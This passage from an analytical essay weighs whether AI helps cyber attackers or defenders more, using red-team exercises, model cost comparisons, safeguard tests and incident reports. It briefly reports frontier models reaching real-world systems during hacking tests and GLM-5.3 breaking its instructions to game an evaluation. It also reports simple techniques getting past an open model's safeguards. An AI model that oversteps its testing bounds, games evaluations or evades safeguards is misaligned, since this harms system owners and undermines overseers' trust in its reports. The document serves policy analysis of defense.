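| OpenAI's Codex with o3 | $24.60 (5 of 40) | $1.79 (19 of 40) | $1.25 (36 of 40) |
| Claude Code | $92.50 (2 of 40) | $1.74 (23 of 40) | $2.34 (35 of 40) |
| Simpler agent with Claude 3.7 | $101.50 (2 of 40) | $2.33 (27 of 40) | $2.75 (24 of 40) |

Once the agent knew about a flaw, exploiting it and repairing it cost about the same. Finding the flaw cost at least 14 times as much as exploiting it. Both sides face that cost, but attackers can avoid it by working from published repairs, and defenders can share it.

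The figures for finding flaws are based on very few successes. The agents also date from early 2025, so the ratios will have changed. The standard for repairs was fairly easy, since a patch succeeded if it stopped one known exploit and the software still passed its tests. Mierczuk and colleagues set a stricter standard, and even newer models did much worse.

In attack-and-defense competitions, each team has a copy of the same vulnerable computer and tries to break into the other team's copy while protecting its own. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) put AI agents into 23 such contests. Defenders repaired a flaw in 54 percent of cases, and attackers broke in 28 percent of the time. But the defenders' success fell to 24 percent when they also had to keep the computer's services running, without which a repair is of little use, and to 15 percent when they had to keep every intruder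 out. The attackers' lead on that last measure was too small to rule out chance. Again, the winner depended on what counted as a successful defense.

### AISI attacks its own network

Over two weeks, AISI's engineers used several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. The attacker in this exercise started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route to that data using tokens that cost less than £150, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route, and they closed it.

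Tokens were a small part of the total cost. Having a model read the source code and list problems was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most staff time. Many of the problems it rated serious were harmless, and only experienced engineers could tell which. If two engineers had spent the two weeks on the project at £500 a day each, their time would have cost £10,000, ten times as much as the tokens.

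Attackers have less work to do than defenders in checking possible flaws. An attacker who tries an exploit learns at once whether it works and can ignore the ones that fail. A defender with a list of a hundred possible flaws has to check them all or risk leaving a real one open. Breunig's comparison of token budgets and the calculations for smart contracts both leave out this work.

### What the simulated networks leave out

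The Last Ones gives the attacker a foothold in the network. A real attacker has to obtain one first, though criminals can buy access for a few hundred dollars. The designers also planted a route through the network, so success is possible if the agent keeps going. A real network may have no such route, or one that takes far more than 32 steps. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies once it has access, but that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

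The simulation has no defenders watching for intruders either, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5 percent chance that someone would notice the agent and remove it, an attack that would otherwise succeed would do so only 19 percent of the time. A model that finishes six times in ten without defenders would finish about once in ten with them. Extra tokens would not help if they led to more steps, since each step would add a chance of detection.

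The chance of detection depends on what the defender has installed. In the test on the institute's own platform, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take over other accounts' credentials.

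## AI developers' spending and the misuse seen so far

Experimenters can give an AI attacker and an AI defender the same model and a fixed budget, but outside the laboratory each side uses whatever models and money it can get. Well-funded developers will keep ahead of misuse only if four premises hold:

- Law-abiding people and companies hold most of the world's compute.
- Their spending buys defense as well as more capable models.
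- The defense reaches poorly protected targets in time.
- Attackers cannot use what the leading developers paid for.

Criminals' ability to download a strong AI model would matter little if defenders had already repaired every important system, and slow repairs would matter less if criminals could never get such a model.

### Who holds the compute

There is good evidence that law-abiding companies hold most of the compute. Five companies own about two-thirds of it, as Yank-Jacobs noted, and the total is growing fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch put the largest operating data center, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts in September 2026, and no criminal gang owns anything comparable.

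*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it identified, and China about 15 percent. Its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. Governments run hacking operations as well as defending themselves, so their compute doesn't belong entirely on the defenders' side.

Attackers also need much less compute than these totals suggest, because they rent it by the task. Ransomware gangs took in about $820 million in 2025. If they spent 1 percent of that on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, they could buy about 178,000 runs of 100 million tokens each, at AISI's estimate of $46 per run. A larger share of the world's compute would help defenders search more systems, but it would not reduce the number of runs the gangs could buy.

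### What the spending buys

AI developers can spend money on making a model more capable, on safeguards against its misuse, or on protecting people who may never use it. Companies publish different information about each kind of spending.

| What the money buys | Whom it protects | What developers usually disclose |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Nobody, until defenders use them | Planned investments and test scores |
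| Safeguards on the developer's own products | People whom misusers of those products would harm | Safety plans and some test results |
| Protection for everyone else | Owners of software and networks | Flaws found and repaired, and grants of free AI use |

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centers. It also counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve, but not how much it spends on carrying out those plans.

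In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got close to that amount. The promise did not cover defense against criminals, but the case shows how little outsiders can infer from a developer's total budget.

The three kinds of spending arguably overlap. Anthropic paid to train Claude Mythos Preview as a capable general model, and Project Glasswing then used it to find flaws in other companies' software. Any budget would list the training as capability spending, but the defenders could not have made these gains without it. On this view, the $35 million in credits that Anthropic committed to open-source security greatly understates its contribution.

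The argument holds only if a developer chooses to give defenders access and they can rely on keeping it. A guest commentary for RUSI warns that British defenders may come to depend on a few outside platforms, whose owners could change their prices or safety rules. Governments could also restrict exports of the models.

Developing more capable models can itself cause break-ins. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems while their developers were testing the models' hacking skills. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

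### Safeguards and downloaded models

The best public comparison of safeguards is Anthropic's test of its own models against a competitor's, so the company had an interest in the result. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never worked against the Claude models that Anthropic protects. The test doesn't show how Claude would do against more elaborate techniques.

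The result of such a test matters less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because people who download a model can cheaply remove its safeguards. The developer also can't withdraw the model later. A leading developer's safeguards therefore deny attackers a capability only until somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model.

### How long the lead lasts

AISI measured that delay for hacking skills in 2026 and found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute tested the models on its simulated company networks and on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

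| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with the nearest results | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated networks | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

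American testers at CAISI (2026) similarly found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, matched a closed model from February at hacking. It was still well behind the strongest American models of the time.

The gap was wider on the simulated networks, which resemble a real attack more closely, but AISI treats those results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. AISI also did little to bring out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

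By the time an open model catches up with a closed one, it can be much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Defenders, such as a hospital checking its own software, benefit from the lower price as much as attackers do. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers, without sending confidential data elsewhere.

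AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the sudden improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. Within months, test results for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 suggested that they could. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 trailed only those two among the models that Z.ai had tried. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, but by early September anyone could download the model.

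Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview can. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview on this skill about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is within AISI's range.

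However, if a model gets an answer by breaking a test's rules, its score overstates the skill the test was meant to measure. Such a trick could still help a criminal if it also worked on a real target. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports a separate evaluation by Irregular in which the model completed some multi-stage attacks but also broke its instructions.

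The strongest closed models remained ahead, and NCC Group, a security company, counts this among the defenders' advantages. Defenders can use the best models openly, while attackers have to hide their activity from the companies that sell the models. This advantage matters most when both sides are searching well-tested software for flaws that weaker models cannot find, and much less when the target has left a password exposed, since an older model can find that too.

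Attackers also use closed models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on computer security, says attackers use cheap open models and also get access to AI models through illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A reseller's customers can use a closed model without dealing with its developer, so they are harder to identify and ban.

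### Whether the defense arrives in time

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of about five months before GLM-5.3 became available for download. By then, open-source maintainers had patched fewer than a fifth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Attackers would still have had to find the rest for themselves, and many were probably too minor to be worth the effort.

Defenders also find it harder to hand work to AI. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that automated systems need a clear sign of success, which attackers get and defenders often don't. Defenders work on live systems, where a faulty patch can stop a business as completely as an attack would, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. Martin quotes Chismon's conclusion that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers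 can".

Extra compute does little to ease this limit, because the scarce resource is the attention of people who understand the system. Chismon does not think the problem is permanent. He suggests organizations start with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses across government networks. He says organizations should keep improving their security by ordinary means rather than wait for such systems.

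### The cryptography disclosure

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. This is the clearest case of developers finding a danger before any known attacker. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

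The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography. Those standards are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery is valid and also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

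Official messages before the statement had been less consistent. On December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint notice the same day, it and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true if an attack would be hard to carry out now and easier later.

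This case is good evidence that rich developers will find dangerous things first, but it does not prove that these companies were first, because a spy agency that had found the same weaknesses would have kept quiet. The two companies made their discoveries within months of each other, although they do not say whether they found the same weaknesses. If two laboratories can do this, a third probably can, and the companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

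Replacing the old cryptography takes much longer than a software update, because every organization has to find where it uses it, often in products that other companies made. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. A hospital or a water company will probably take longer, because Anthropic and OpenAI have more money and engineers than nearly anyone else who has to make the change, and they knew about the problem before the public did.

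If a developer released one of these models in January 2027 and open-weight models matched it four to seven months later, people could download an equivalent between May and August, about when the two companies expect to finish. AISI measured that lag only for hacking skills, so it may not apply to mathematics. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. If the lag did apply, organizations that started switching late would still be using the old methods when attackers became able to break them. Switching also would not protect old secrets if somebody had recorded the encrypted messages and the weakness allowed them to be read.

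### The misuse on record

For most of 2026, far more flaws were found, but attacks did not rise to match. On November 3, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne said the risk came from old weaknesses that organizations had tolerated for too long, not from new methods of attack.

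Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agentic frameworks, programs that direct an AI model through the steps of an intrusion. Many of these programs were meant to help companies test their own defenses. The most prominent was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. According to Martin, the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

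The November report does not necessarily contradict the statement from earlier in the month, because exploitation of newly discovered flaws can stay level while attackers use AI to find exposed keys and other old mistakes. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools inside the frameworks offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. But the frameworks searched faster and more thoroughly, and cost little to run. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

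Other countries have also reported more attacks. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

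Influence campaigns have produced weaker results. OpenAI announced in October that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operation's AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. OpenAI could ban these people because they used its own service, but account bans can't stop someone who runs a downloaded model.

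### What the incident counts can show

A rise in AI-assisted attacks shows that attackers have adopted AI, but total attacks may have risen much less. If a gang that breaks into 100 companies a year switches from manual searching to an AI framework, the number of AI-assisted attacks goes from 0 to 100 but the number of victims stays the same. Japan's figures avoid this problem because they include every breach by unauthorized access, with or without AI. But a single break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports, and organizations may report a breach long after it happens.

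Investigators also find some attacks more easily than others. The NCSC says that current frameworks make a lot of noise inside a network and are easy to detect, but that future ones may not be. If attackers' tools become harder to detect, the number of known attacks could fall while the damage increases.

The lack of a known catastrophe is also hard to interpret. In October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, which in his view weakened the case for banning open models. He is right that a ban would need more evidence than a test score. But victims rarely learn which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a tool and for investigators to publish their findings. The NCSC's report, published seven weeks later, blames cheap open models in general without naming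 GLM-5.3.

None of the counts include a loss rate, the most informative measure for card fraud, so they cannot show whether defenders as a whole are losing. They do show that attackers are reaching organizations that have not taken basic precautions, even though those organizations' governments and the companies that make the best models have far larger budgets than the attackers.

### Does new technology change the balance at all?

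The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok would expect the alarm about AI misuse to pass. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), he pointed out that the cost of computing had fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, giving criminals far more computing power, but hackers had not overwhelmed the internet. The rate of death in war has varied a great deal since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend, despite tanks and aircraft. Sequencing a genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. He suggested this may be because every attacker is also a defender. A hacker has to protect his own computers and a conquering army has to hold what it takes, so a tool that makes attacking easier may not change who ends up stronger.

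His evidence puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a sudden collapse of defense. But it measures outcomes, which depend on how much each side spends as well as on the offense-defense balance. If defenders had to triple their spending to keep losses steady, the balance would have shifted toward attackers even though losses had not changed. Such a record therefore doesn't show that defenders could have relaxed their efforts.

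Stable outcomes may also depend on defenders having time to react. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to turn a published patch into an exploit, while a company needs 2 days to prepare the update and 14 days to test and approve it. The company finishes two weeks before the attacker. If AI makes all the technical work ten times faster but testing and approval still take 14 days, the attacker needs 3 days and the company slightly more than 14. The company is then exposed for about 11 days, even though both sides have the same technology and improved equally at using it.

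Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more, because both have too many different goals. Defenders could gain more if AI reliably does the work that currently overwhelms them and they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. They could then use their ability to slow attackers down. Attackers could gain more if organizations add vulnerable AI components to their systems, put too much information or control in one place, or remove the manual controls that would let them keep working during an attack.

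The Center for a New American Security argued in *Tipping the Scales* that the best AI might become too expensive for defenders to use on everything they own, while an attacker could still afford to use it on a few chosen targets. At $85 a run, AISI's estimate for Claude Opus, a company would pay $850,000 to search 10,000 different systems once, while an attacker who picked ten of them would pay $850. A shared defense would cut the company's cost sharply, so the concern is most serious for organizations with a lot of unusual or home-made software.

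The center also argued that unreliable AI favors attackers who do not care about collateral damage, which is similar to Chismon's point about live systems. Its proposed remedies include research that helps defense more than offense and better security at AI developers. Neither center treats a larger total budget as enough, since both expect the result to depend on how defenders spend and what they install.

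Lawfare was more pessimistic about controlling access. It argued that open-weight models had already become very useful for hacking, so limiting the leading models to trustworthy users could no longer keep the capability from attackers. That may be right about routine attacks on weak targets, but it is too pessimistic about the hardest work, such as the cryptographic discoveries, where a delay of even a few months gives defenders time to start replacing what is vulnerable.

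### Biology

Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 report left open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. It predates Mythos Preview, so it understates what attackers can now do with AI. Its findings on biology are more worrying, as one study it cites found that offense has the advantage. Several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

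All four premises are weaker in this field. Compute does not manufacture or distribute vaccines, and AI developers contribute to defense mainly by making their own products refuse dangerous requests. Open-weight models already undermine this. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, and it refused none of the potentially dangerous ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

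An attacker who downloads a model still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make a weapon, and there is no reliable evidence of how much those obstacles have shrunk. Governments can control access to some of these regardless of who has the better AI. Governments pay for this defense, which consists of physical controls and public health, so AI developers' budgets do not show how much of it exists.
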